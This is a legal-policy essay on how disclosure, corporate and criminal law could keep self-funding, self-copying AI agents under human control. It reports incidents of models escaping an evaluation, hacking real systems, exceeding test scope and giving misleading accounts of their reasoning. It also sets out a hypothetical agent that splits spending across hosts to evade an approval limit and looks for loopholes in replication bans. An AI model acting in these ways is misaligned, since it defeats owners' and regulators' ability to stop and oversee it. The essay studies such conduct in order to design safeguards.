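- **Substantial control:** the person can direct the company whatever their shareholding, for instance by choosing most of its directors.

The control test is necessary because the ownership test is easy to avoid. If five friends each hold 20% of a company, none reaches the 25% ownership threshold, but the one who picks the directors still meets the control test.

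Both tests can identify only a human being, even when an agent makes the decisions. Suppose the director in the example also holds the company's only share and does whatever the agent tells him. The American statute on beneficial owners excludes anyone who acts as a nominee "on behalf of another individual", and British law treats a nominee's shares as belonging to whoever he holds them for. An agent is neither an individual nor a legal person, so neither provision would identify anyone other than the director, and he would probably count as the beneficial owner. This misdescribes who is running the company, but it gives the regulator somebody to question and ought to make the director think harder before taking the job.

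### Four disclosure regimes

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 is not law, but countries that neglect FATF standards risk being put on a public list, which makes banks wary of them. Since a revision in March 2022, the recommendation has called on countries to make companies identify their beneficial owners, and to keep that information in a register or an equally efficient system. To comply, countries must also license nominees, ban them, or make them disclose whom they act for.

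The United States has a strong ownership disclosure law that now applies to very few companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report when the duty began in 2024. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there. FinCEN's website still listed the exemption in January 2026, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on how the law could tell AI agents apart. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, reversing an Alabama judge who had found it unconstitutional, but did not address the exemption. Congress may therefore require this information, but FinCEN has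 chosen not to collect it from American companies. States such as Delaware and Wyoming also let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners.

The UK has had a public register of people with significant control since 2016. It covers anyone with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, anyone who can appoint or remove most of its directors, and anyone who otherwise has significant influence or control. For years, the registrar accepted whatever names companies supplied. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and people with significant control have had to verify their identity, and existing ones had a year to do so. The check confirms that a person exists and is who they claim to be, but not that they control the company, so a director who signs for an AI agent would pass it with his own passport.

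A 2018 directive required EU countries to open their registers of beneficial owners to the public. In the Sovim case in November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement, ruling that letting anyone look up an owner's details was a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering, and member states had until July 2026 to apply those provisions. A public register of who operates which AI agent would hold similar personal details and could be struck down for the same reason. A register open only to regulators, hosts and people an agent has harmed would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

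| Regime | Who counts | Who can look | Weakness if an agent runs the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FATF Recommendation 24 | Whoever ultimately owns or controls the company, with a threshold no higher than 25% | National authorities | Countries must turn it into law and enforce it |
| US Corporate Transparency Act | Owners of 25% or more, and anyone with substantial control | Mainly the authorities | American companies are exempt |
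| UK register | Holders of more than 25%, and anyone with significant influence or control | Anyone | Checks identity but not control |
| EU registers | Holders of roughly 25% or more, and anyone who controls the company by other means | Authorities, banks, and people with a legitimate interest | An injured customer may have to prove an interest before looking |

### Buying an anonymous company

Under FATF standards, firms that set up companies for customers should establish who those customers are. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, tested whether they do. In 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. In each email, they asked for a company and tried to find out which identity documents the firm required. A firm complied fully only if it asked for certified photo identification.

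In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. American firms did worst. In the baseline version, where the customer came from a wealthy country with little corruption, American firms sent 108 replies that stated terms without refusing the business. They asked for no photo identification in 92 of these and complied fully in only three. Firms elsewhere sent 492 such replies, asking for no photo identification in 97 and complying fully in 211.

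The researchers also varied the emails at random. Mentioning the FATF's rules made no significant difference. Some customers came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement, which should have made firms more careful. Fewer firms replied to these customers, but *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that compliance fell too. Compliance also fell when the customer offered to pay extra. Most emails from a customer who seemed to have links to terrorism got no answer. Outside the United States, the share was 58%, compared with 45% for the baseline version.

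Surprisingly, an untraceable company was about three times as hard to get in tax havens as in rich countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found that firms in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, complied less than those in developing countries or havens. Rich countries had pressed the havens to tighten their laws while doing less at home, which suggests that outside pressure can work.

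The experiment has limits. The researchers found the firms through Google searches, since many countries keep no list of them. They recorded what firms wrote but didn't complete a purchase, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. More than half of the emails got no reply, and nobody knows how those firms would have treated a customer they wanted.

A repeat in 2020 and 2021 used a pool of more than 6,000 firms and made 5,400 approaches. Findley, Gullo and colleagues scored the rules on financial secrecy and money laundering in 61 jurisdictions, and found that by 2015 even the worst scored better than most of the best had in 1990. Yet their initial results from the repeat showed no improvement in how firms treated customers who wanted a company, and possibly a decline. Though preliminary, these results suggest that passing a disclosure law for AI agents may not be enough to secure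 compliance.

The customers in these experiments existed only as names on emails, and an AI agent would look much the same to a firm that sells companies. Many firms were still willing to deal with these customers. A regulator could test hosting companies the same way, by sending applications from invented customers and publishing how many hosts asked who was in charge. This would cost little and, like the undercover visits to gun dealers, would test how businesses act rather than their written policies.

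### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that a company need not have a human being in it, even one who only signs. In Bayern (2019), *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, he says nearly every lawyer would deny that software can buy a house or file a lawsuit, but he thinks the limited liability company (LLC) makes both possible in practice. An LLC is a legal person, its owners are called members, and a private operating agreement determines how it makes decisions. If the agreement commits the company to follow a program's output, and the company can exist without members, then a legal person acts on the program's decisions and nobody inside the company can overrule them.

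Most of the dispute is over whether an LLC can exist without members. The main critic, Matt Scherer, objects that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern (2019) replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute describes when an LLC survives the loss of its last member. Virginia lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The model statute that many states have copied dissolves a memberless LLC after 90 days, but Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Even dissolution only begins the winding up of the company, which can take years.

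Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd and that judges would block it, as they block other technical abuses of statutes. Bayern answers with a hypothetical in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. They have lost nothing, and it isn't clear what a court should do with the house.

Bayern's argument about wording is the stronger one, but the house example was chosen to favor it. If someone set up a memberless company so that an agent could keep paying for servers after its operator had ordered it to stop, a court would have the substantive reason to intervene that Bayern says is missing. It could treat the company as the Supreme Court treated Averill in Gregory v. Helvering, as validly formed but outside what the statute was meant to cover. Both this view and Bayern's are predictions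 about what courts would do.

LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern has shown how an algorithm can obtain legal personhood, but is much more alarmed by it. LoPucki warns, in a line Bayern quotes, that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the idea. Bayern agrees that legislatures could close the gap. Requiring every LLC to have a member would not be enough, because companies can be members of each other, and an operating agreement can leave human members with no practical power. One permissive state would also keep the gap open, since other states normally let the state of formation govern a company's internal affairs. A rule for businesses that sell servers would avoid both problems, because it would not depend on where or how the customer was formed.

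### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose instead to give AI agents a legal entity. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Forming one would require disclosing the owners, and a sale would take effect only when the new owner appeared in a public record.

The system relies on digital keys. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, and the manager can issue more limited keys to other AI systems. If the shop had an A-corp, for example, Clerk could give one copy of itself a key to read customers' messages and another a key to make purchases of up to $100. A bank or host would check each key against a national registry in a fraction of a second. An action taken with a valid key would count as the A-corp's, whichever copy or model took it, so a court would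 not have to decide which program was "really" Clerk. Anyone Clerk harmed could sue the A-corp, and an investigator could trace the A-corp to the shop's owner.

Owners would normally lose no more than they had put in, as with an ordinary company. Arbel and colleagues expect courts to make owners pay more when an A-corp has too little money for the risks it takes, or when it conceals fraud. They doubt that enough people would adopt the system voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check beforehand whether the AI is registered, and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. They therefore want registration to become compulsory eventually, and want businesses that fail to check an agent's credentials to share liability for what it does.

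This would make self-funding visible without forbidding it. An A-corp is supposed to own the money and computing that its agents need, so one that earned its running costs would be working as intended. Rule F could still apply if the owner had to approve spending above the limit. Copying is harder to fit into this scheme. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent would hesitate to copy itself because each copy needs a share of the A-corp's assets, while a copy outside the system would struggle to buy computing. But if a copy costs $24 a day to run and earns $30, the original gives up only the start-up money and may get it back within a week or two. Their argument about copies outside the system is stronger, provided that sellers of computing refuse unregistered customers.

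The larger weakness is that the A-corp is designed to separate ownership from control. The registry would name the shop's owner, but Clerk would hold the master key. The owner could perhaps wind the A-corp up, which is slow, or persuade its bank to freeze the account. A legislature concerned about agents that nobody can switch off should allow an A-corp to be registered only if its owner keeps a separate key that can cancel all the others.

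### Attribution and veil-piercing in Ohio and Missouri

A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469* (2025), would forbid something like an A-corp. It would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property and void the appointment of one as a company's officer, director or manager. Section 1357.05 would attribute all assets that an AI system generates, manages or is otherwise associated with to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".

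Attribution is useful for self-funding because, if Clerk earns $30,000, the shop's owner can't tell the tax authority or a creditor that the money belongs to the software. But the section has two drafting problems. First, three different companies might have developed the model, sold the agent and put it to work, and the bill does not rank them. Second, the word "managed" is too broad. Read literally, the section would attribute a customer's pension to a broker who uses an AI system to manage it. A court would surely avoid that result, but the sponsors could prevent it more reliably by adding that the section does not affect property that already belongs to someone else.

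Attribution also lets an operator argue that there is no self-funding, because Clerk's money is legally the shop's and the shop is therefore paying for its own software. Rule F would still apply, since it limits what an agent spends, whoever owns the money, but a ban on agents that "use their own funds" would not, because no agent in Ohio would have any.

The operator may itself be a shell company, and the bill has a clause for that. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", which means making a company's owners pay its debts. In Ohio they generally require that the owner controlled the company completely and used that control for fraud or something similarly unlawful. Section 1357.11 lists three situations:

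- Someone deliberately gave an AI-related company too little money, to avoid paying for damage.
- Someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm that AI caused.
- A parent company or key stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

The text introduces the list as a limit on liability, though it looks like an expansion. A parent company has no liability under the veil-piercing doctrine for breaches of the bill "unless" the claimant proves one of the three. Strohacker (2025) reads the clause the same way in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for Ohio's legislative staff. The clause does not make that proof sufficient, so a claimant might also have to meet the courts' ordinary test. Suppose someone sets up a company with $500 to run an agent, and the agent causes $200,000 of damage.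 The victim would have to prove that the owner chose $500 to avoid paying for such damage, and not because the business seemed likely to cost little to run.

Missouri's bill began with nearly the same list but used it to give judges a power, whereas Ohio's clause gives parent companies a defence. According to the official summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, if an AI system causes significant harm, a court "may pierce the corporate veil" in any of the three situations. The committee that revised the bill then removed this clause. Its version, which the House published as a substitute for two bills, keeps the attribution of assets but adds a safe harbour. A company that follows the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would thereby show proper oversight and escape punitive damages and criminal blame, even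 for gross negligence. The framework is general guidance, so a company could follow it conscientiously without checking whether it can stop every copy of its agent.

| | Ohio bill | Missouri, as introduced | Missouri, after committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets belong to | The person responsible for development, deployment or operation | A responsible person or organisation | The responsible people or organisations |
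| Veil-piercing | Barred unless the claimant proves one of three grounds | Allowed on the same three grounds | No clause |
| Safe harbour | None | None in the summary | For following the federal framework |

The committee also excluded people who release AI systems free under an open-source licence from its definition of "developer", but the asset clause doesn't use that word. It attributes assets to whoever is responsible for "the AI development", so a volunteer who gave an agent away could have a claim to the money that strangers' copies earn, and owe tax on it.

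Veil-piercing, in any version, works only if there is someone behind the company to hold liable. It would help against a parent company that set up an underfunded subsidiary to run an agent. If a memberless company rents the servers and its founder left long ago, piercing the veil would reach no one, and the authorities would have to look for a developer who still takes a share of the income, or for the host.

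### Registers of agents and of computing customers

A register of agents could begin with the agent instead of the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which each agent is a registered legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. Software would check an agent's actions against digital legal documents as the agent acts. The paper's definition of an agent includes one that another agent created, "including a copy of itself", and a system of several agents acting together. Porter, the program with Clerk's memory and a different name, would therefore need a registered link to an identified legal person. The 36 extra instances for the shop's sale would work for only an afternoon, and the shop could perhaps register them as one system instead of making 36 entries.

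A "legal person" can be a company, though. If the agent's register names a Delaware LLC, and neither Delaware nor FinCEN knows who owns that LLC, the regulator learns little beyond the company's name. A-corps avoid this by requiring human owners. AULA would need a similar rule, or would have to rely on company registers that reliably identify owners. Blycha and colleagues also list participants outside the framework among its limits, and an agent built to escape control would presumably be such a participant.

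The May draft of the British superintelligence bill places disclosure duties on computing suppliers. Suppliers designated under clause 12 would keep the customer registers already described and regularly report to the government their total capacity and the share that goes to each large customer. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its computing for an offence under the bill.

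These duties are suited to finding a company that is training a giant model, but they would mostly miss a self-funding agent. The government would have to give priority to suppliers with a significant national share, and the returns would list only customers above a set proportion of a supplier's capacity. An agent that spends $4,000 a day would use a tiny share of a large data centre's capacity. ControlAI also defines computing as capacity on equipment designed or configured mainly to accelerate AI workloads. An agent that runs its program on an ordinary server and sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere uses no such equipment at its own host. The register would show the company that hosts the model, and the agent would be one of that company's many customers. To find agents, the clause would have to cover ordinary servers and require disclosure of who controls the customer as well as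 who the customer is.

Under Clause 38, a person abroad counts as acting in the UK if they direct, control or materially influence activities there, or cause someone to carry them out. A court may consider who approved the funding, who could end the project, who allocated staff and computing, and who set the technical objectives. These factors describe control better than a 25% shareholding does, and a law on agents could use them. If an investor in Singapore paid for an agent on servers in Manchester and could have cancelled it, the investor would be in control, whoever's name was on the account.

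The clause is weaker in the reverse case, where the investor lives in London and the servers, staff and other steps are all abroad. The draft's exemption for activity wholly outside the UK would then apply. Such limits are normal in criminal law, but agents can move between countries more easily than factories can. A civil duty to obey a stop order could reasonably depend on where the controller lives, so that a controller in London would still be bound after moving the servers to Iceland.

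### A wallet that only the agent can open

Suppose Clerk holds the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000. Under Ohio's attribution rule, the money belongs to the shop's owner, so she could truthfully name herself as the beneficial owner on a disclosure form. But she couldn't hand the money over if a court ordered her to, and if she told Clerk to stop spending it, Clerk might not stop. No person meets the control test, even though she meets the ownership test.

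Disclosure can still work when Clerk tries to buy hosting, which it needs because a wallet cannot run a program. The host can ask who controls it. Qu and colleagues argue that pressure on providers would make self-sustaining agents rarer but not impossible, because such agents could spread across companies and countries. That is probably right, but making them rarer may be enough, because every host that refuses an anonymous customer slows replication and makes it easier for removals to keep up.

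A host would ask "Which human controls this?", and existing law handles the answer "none" badly. British companies can declare that nobody meets the conditions for significant control, which is normal for a company with hundreds of small shareholders. Under FATF standards, a bank that finds no owner or controller identifies the senior manager instead. When FinCEN wrote the American rule, it expected every company to have at least one person in substantial control. All of these approaches assume that there are people inside the company and that the only difficulty is choosing which to name. British law ensures that there are people by requiring every company to have at least one human director. But a memberless LLC that follows a program may have no manager to identify.

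For agents, an answer of "none" should therefore be a reason to refuse service. Under FATF standards, banks already should not open an account if they cannot identify the customer's beneficial owner. A provider can refuse service without a trial or proof that anyone meant harm. Refusal also works when there is nobody to prosecute, whereas the firearms model and veil-piercing do not.

This would reward lying, because a customer who honestly answers "none" gets nothing, while one who supplies a stranger's name gets a server. The shell-company experiments suggest that many firms would not look closely. Checking a passport would not solve this, as the British register shows. Before opening the account, a host could instead require the person named to stop the agent and start it again, and it could repeat the test later without warning. A nominee who had only lent his name would fail. One who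 passed would be able to stop the agent and would know that a regulator could order him to, which is most of what Rules R and F are meant to secure. The test would cover only that host's servers, so it would not reveal copies elsewhere.

A host needs to take more care when cutting off an agent that is already running. If its operator dies or goes bankrupt, an agent that books appointments for a clinic could lose its only controller overnight. The host should immediately stop the agent from adding servers or copying itself elsewhere, then allow perhaps three days for someone to take responsibility and pass the test. If nobody does, the host should suspend the agent and keep its data for investigators.

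Asking the question would take little effort, because most customers could answer with their own names. The demonstration takes more, so a host could require it only for accounts that run agents and spend more than a modest amount, or that give some reason for doubt. Any threshold would let through a few agents at $24 a day, but a host could still shut those down if they caused trouble.

Hosts in countries without such a rule would attract the customers that others refused. The FATF has faced the same problem with banks and shell companies, and it responds by naming the countries that fall short and letting other countries' banks treat them with suspicion. The results from tax havens suggest that this pressure can change how firms behave, but the American results suggest that it works less well on countries powerful enough to ignore it. The largest cloud companies are also American, so an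 international rule on hosting agents would depend heavily on whether the United States applied it.

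## When the agent, and not a person, chooses the route

The person who controls an agent may have committed no offence, even when the host knows who that person is. The structuring offence depends on a person's purpose, and the 2022 straw-purchase offence depends on what the buyer knew or had reasonable cause to believe. Someone who gives an agent a lawful goal and leaves the method to it may have no guilty purpose or knowledge.

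Suppose the shop's owner tells Clerk to answer every customer within a minute. Clerk works out that this will take $1,200 of computing a day, more than Rule F allows without approval. It splits the spending among three hosts instead of asking, so that no host sees the total, as in the earlier example. The owner didn't suggest the split, doesn't know about it, and would have approved the spending if asked.

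### The argument that nobody is liable

If the legislature had added a structuring offence to Rule F, the owner's lawyer could argue as follows:

1. The offence requires a person who split the spending for the purpose of escaping approval.
2. The owner had no such purpose.
3. Clerk chose the split, but Clerk is not a legal person and cannot commit an offence.
4. Therefore nobody is guilty.

The argument also assumes, plausibly, that nobody else had the purpose. One company may have trained the model to finish its tasks, another may have connected it to a payment system, and neither planned the split. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act has trouble with such cases, because it assumes that lawmakers can divide responsibility among people with clearly separate roles.

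### Evidence that agents work round restrictions

Real incidents fit the second premise. More than a thousand agents took part in the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's internal evaluation, and they acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, 2026). OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the exercise but described the break-in as inadvertent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Even Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, TechCentral.ie reports. Meta has since acknowledged that one of its models hacked another company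 after a testing error gave the model internet access, according to MeriTalk.

Anthropic's models have behaved similarly. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one, a model told a police department that it had seen someone matching a description in a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the effects of these milder cases to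 be minimal.

The hacking incidents provide little evidence of how often a shop's agent would misbehave on an ordinary day. They happened in security exercises where the models were told to attack simulated targets, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. None of these exercises tested whether a model would look for a gap in a statute. The closest evidence is a business simulation that Anthropic mentions, in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing after earlier calling it unethical. But price-fixing is plainly illegal in most countries, so this was not avoidance. The evidence does show that an agent may continue a task when a restriction should stop it, even though no person wants it to.

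### Rules that need no purpose

The first premise is true of a structuring offence but not of most of the other techniques. Rule F, aggregation and stop orders work the same way whether a person or an agent chose the method.

Rule G, the invented general anti-avoidance rule, has a purpose test, but the test depends on what can be inferred from the steps themselves, so it could apply to steps an agent designed. The regulator would ask whether the split makes sense apart from the approval requirement. Using three hosts is sensible if the service can survive the failure of one. If Clerk needs all three running at once, the split makes the service less reliable, and it is reasonable to conclude that a main purpose was to hide the total.

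This leaves offences that depend on somebody's state of mind, which include most of those that carry long prison terms.

### What the owner knew

An owner who had no guilty purpose may still have known more than she admits. In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to look for relevant patents without telling him about the copying. The company was liable for inducing patent infringement only if it knew of the patent, but the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness met this requirement. A defendant is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately acts to avoid learning it. The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law.

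If Clerk's log had shown unexplained payments to two new hosts and the owner had switched it off to avoid seeing more, she would probably meet both conditions for wilful blindness. An owner who never read the log would not, because neglect is not deliberate action. Wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, and structuring still requires a purpose, even after Congress relaxed its mental element in response to Ratzlaf. The doctrine would therefore be more useful for an offence of knowingly letting an agent break the ban.

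Innocent agency covers an owner who has the purpose but leaves the method to Clerk. Under 18 U.S.C. 2(b), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is guilty if the act would be a federal offence "if directly performed by him or another". An owner who told Clerk to find a way to spend more without the approval request would be using Clerk as her instrument. She would not have caused the split wilfully if she had asked only for quick answers.

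Section 2(b) would also fit badly with Rule R, which forbids agents, but not people, to start copies. The owner would have committed no offence by starting the copy directly, and "another" probably means another person. A legislature that wanted to use section 2(b) should therefore address the ban to people, for example by forbidding anyone to cause or allow an agent to start an unapproved copy.

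### Recklessness

Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and unreasonably taking it. In R v G (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the boys had not realised that the fire might spread.

ControlAI's May draft of the British superintelligence bill has a broader test. Under clause 8, a developer can be reckless by failing to give "due consideration" to a substantial risk, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. The clause also makes recklessness easier to prove. It presumes a substantial risk if the developer's work is materially connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as obtaining money. If the developer breached an official precaution materially connected with the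 risk, the breach establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A developer could therefore face life imprisonment for a risk they never considered. That penalty is too severe for a standard of fault so close to negligence, but the same structure would suit civil fines for operators who leave out required safeguards. If an operator had no block on opening new hosting accounts and the agent then opened some, the operator would have to explain why leaving out the block was not careless.

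Clause 8 also requires the court to consider whether the defendant ignored warnings or test results. This is the part most worth copying, because after the incidents of 2026 few operators can say that an agent working round a restriction was unforeseeable. Clause 23 would balance it with a self-reporting scheme, open only to those who had taken prescribed precautions, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop them from reporting accidents. An owner who discovered Clerk's three accounts and reported them within hours ought to benefit from something similar.

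### Strict liability and objective standards

Strict liability would avoid the argument, because the owner would be liable for what Clerk did regardless of what she knew. A 2025 Rhode Island bill takes this approach to some harms. According to O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in *Law-Following AI*, the bill would make developers of certain models strictly liable if a model injured a third party through conduct that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it.

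Imagining a human in the agent's place would not supply the missing state of mind under Rule R, because people cannot copy themselves and so no tort or crime exists for comparison. An unapproved copy may also have injured nobody yet, and the rule is meant to stop it before it does.

American courts accept strict liability more readily when the penalty is small. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to others. His fine was $250. In Staples v. United States (1994), where the maximum sentence was ten years, the Court required proof that the defendant knew his gun had the features that made it a machine gun. A ban on replication could use strict liability for modest fines and for the cost of shutting a copy down, but not for prison sentences.

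*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) takes a position between strict liability and a search for guilty minds. It proposes that, where a legal rule depends on intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It also proposes that, where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Without such rules, a business could lower its legal duties by replacing an employee with software.

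Courts sometimes apply a subjective test, requiring proof of a guilty mind, because people who fear liability for honest mistakes will avoid lawful and valuable activity. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that there is no reason to give a program the same protection, because it has no liberty to lose and does not censor itself out of fear.

This argument is persuasive when the remedy is money, as it mostly is in their examples, defamation and copyright. It is much weaker when the penalty is prison, because the defendant would be the owner, who might give up a useful agent rather than risk a sentence for something it did overnight.

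Reasonableness can at least be made fairly concrete. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the appeal court's opinion in Gregory's tax case, suggested in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947) that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a block on new hosting accounts costs $300 a year and lowers the yearly chance of an unapproved copy from 2% to 0.5%. If such a copy causes $50,000 of damage on average, the block prevents an expected loss of 0.015 × $50,000 = $750, so an owner who left it out was careless.

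The choice of standard matters most for people who meant no harm. Two owners, for example, might give Clerk the same lawful goal. One has taken every recommended precaution and received no warning, while the other has read three alerts about new hosting accounts and done nothing.

| Standard | Careful owner | Owner who ignored the alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Not liable | Not liable |
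| Wilful blindness | Not liable | Liable only if she also took steps to avoid learning more |
| Recklessness | Not liable | Probably liable |
| Reasonable care | Not liable | Liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable |

Reasonable care gives the best result for civil penalties. For prison, recklessness in its ordinary sense is the lowest standard that seems fair.

### Could Clerk have a purpose?

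The third premise combines two claims, that Clerk is not a legal person and that it therefore cannot break the law. A legislature could make Clerk a legal person. In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison, as Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) recounts. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper is excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. Personhood would not give Clerk such an officeholder.

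The second claim doesn't follow from the first. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that rights and duties are separable. Young children have rights but few duties, so an agent, which they would call a "legal actor", could have duties without rights. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a person.

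A finding that Clerk had a purpose would be useful if the law attributed that purpose to someone who can pay a fine. American companies have been criminally liable for their employees' acts since New York Central Railroad v. United States (1909), even when the directors knew nothing. A statute could likewise attribute an agent's purpose to the business that runs it. The shop would pay the fine, and nobody would go to prison for a plan that only Clerk had made.

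Somebody would still have to prove the purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring it from outward signs, as courts do with people. Agents often write out their reasoning, but it can be misleading evidence of their purpose. In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it regretted relying on what Claude said it believed. A fuller investigation concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless.

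For part of that investigation, the researchers used a method that no court could apply to a human defendant. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence in front of it and checked whether its actions changed. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued until it had unambiguous evidence that its targets were real.

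A regulator could use the same method on Clerk. Suppose the regulator repeated the decision 100 times with Rule F in force and 100 times without it. If Clerk used three hosts in 70 of the runs with the rule and 5 of the runs without it, the rule was very probably the reason for the split. If the figures were 70 and 68, it probably wasn't. The regulator would need the original model and a complete record, so operators and model companies would have to preserve both after an incident. An agent might also behave differently if it recognised the test, and Anthropic is cautious about how far its simulations apply to the real world.

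### Agents designed to obey the law

Fines and prison influence an agent only through the people around it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue that developers should build agents to obey the law, especially for high-stakes work such as government. A law-following agent would be loyal to its user but would refuse to break the law for them. We don't blame a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require that. Current models can already read statutes and reason about them, so developers would not have to translate each law into code.

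They are less certain what to require of private businesses. One modest option is to make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so in tests. Another is to let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent induced them to sign. Under a replication ban, courts could refuse to enforce a hosting contract that an agent made to avoid seeking approval, which would give hosts a reason to check for approval before supplying the server.

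Design is not yet reliable enough to replace the other measures. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents as a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%. That is a large improvement, but a law-following agent that fails at anything like that rate still needs a host that can switch it off.

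### The words of a ban or its purpose

A law-following agent also needs a way to interpret the law. If Clerk obeyed only the wording of Rule R, it could hire a freelancer to start the copy, or start a different model with Clerk's memory and goals, and still conclude that it had followed the law. An agent that kept searching for such routes would be worse than a human tax adviser, because it could work for every operator at once.

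O’Keefe and colleagues consider two other methods. An agent could use its own judgement about what the law means, but this might lead it to eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties it to a human authority. They add that the agent's prediction must not take into account its own ability to bribe a judge or hide evidence.

Predicting how a court would rule is the better of the two methods, but it has a drawback in avoidance cases. In a criminal case, the court might apply the rule of lenity and read the ban narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the stolen aeroplane in McBoyle. An agent that predicted this would conclude that it could go ahead. But lenity exists to protect people from punishment without fair warning, and an agent that declines to copy itself doesn't need that protection. Clerk should therefore follow a broader reading of Rule R than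 a court would apply when deciding whether to convict its owner.

An agent could also use a rule's purpose to excuse breaking it. Clerk might reason that Rule R exists to keep agents under control, that this particular copy is harmless, and that it therefore doesn't need approval. The biased reasoning that Anthropic found in its models makes this a realistic worry. The purpose should therefore only extend what the words forbid. Clerk should not take a forbidden step without approval, and it should also ask the owner before taking a permitted step that might defeat the purpose.

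Clerk would need a simple way to recognise doubtful cases, or it would ask so often that the owner stopped reading the requests. It could use the stop test, checking before each step whether the owner's ordinary stop order would still reach everything Clerk had started. For Rule F, it could check whether the owner would see the full total in one place.

This approach would be wrong for the law in general. An accountant's agent would be useless if it refused every deduction it thought Congress might regret. Bans on replication and self-funding are different because they require a person's decision, which an agent in doubt can usually get by asking.
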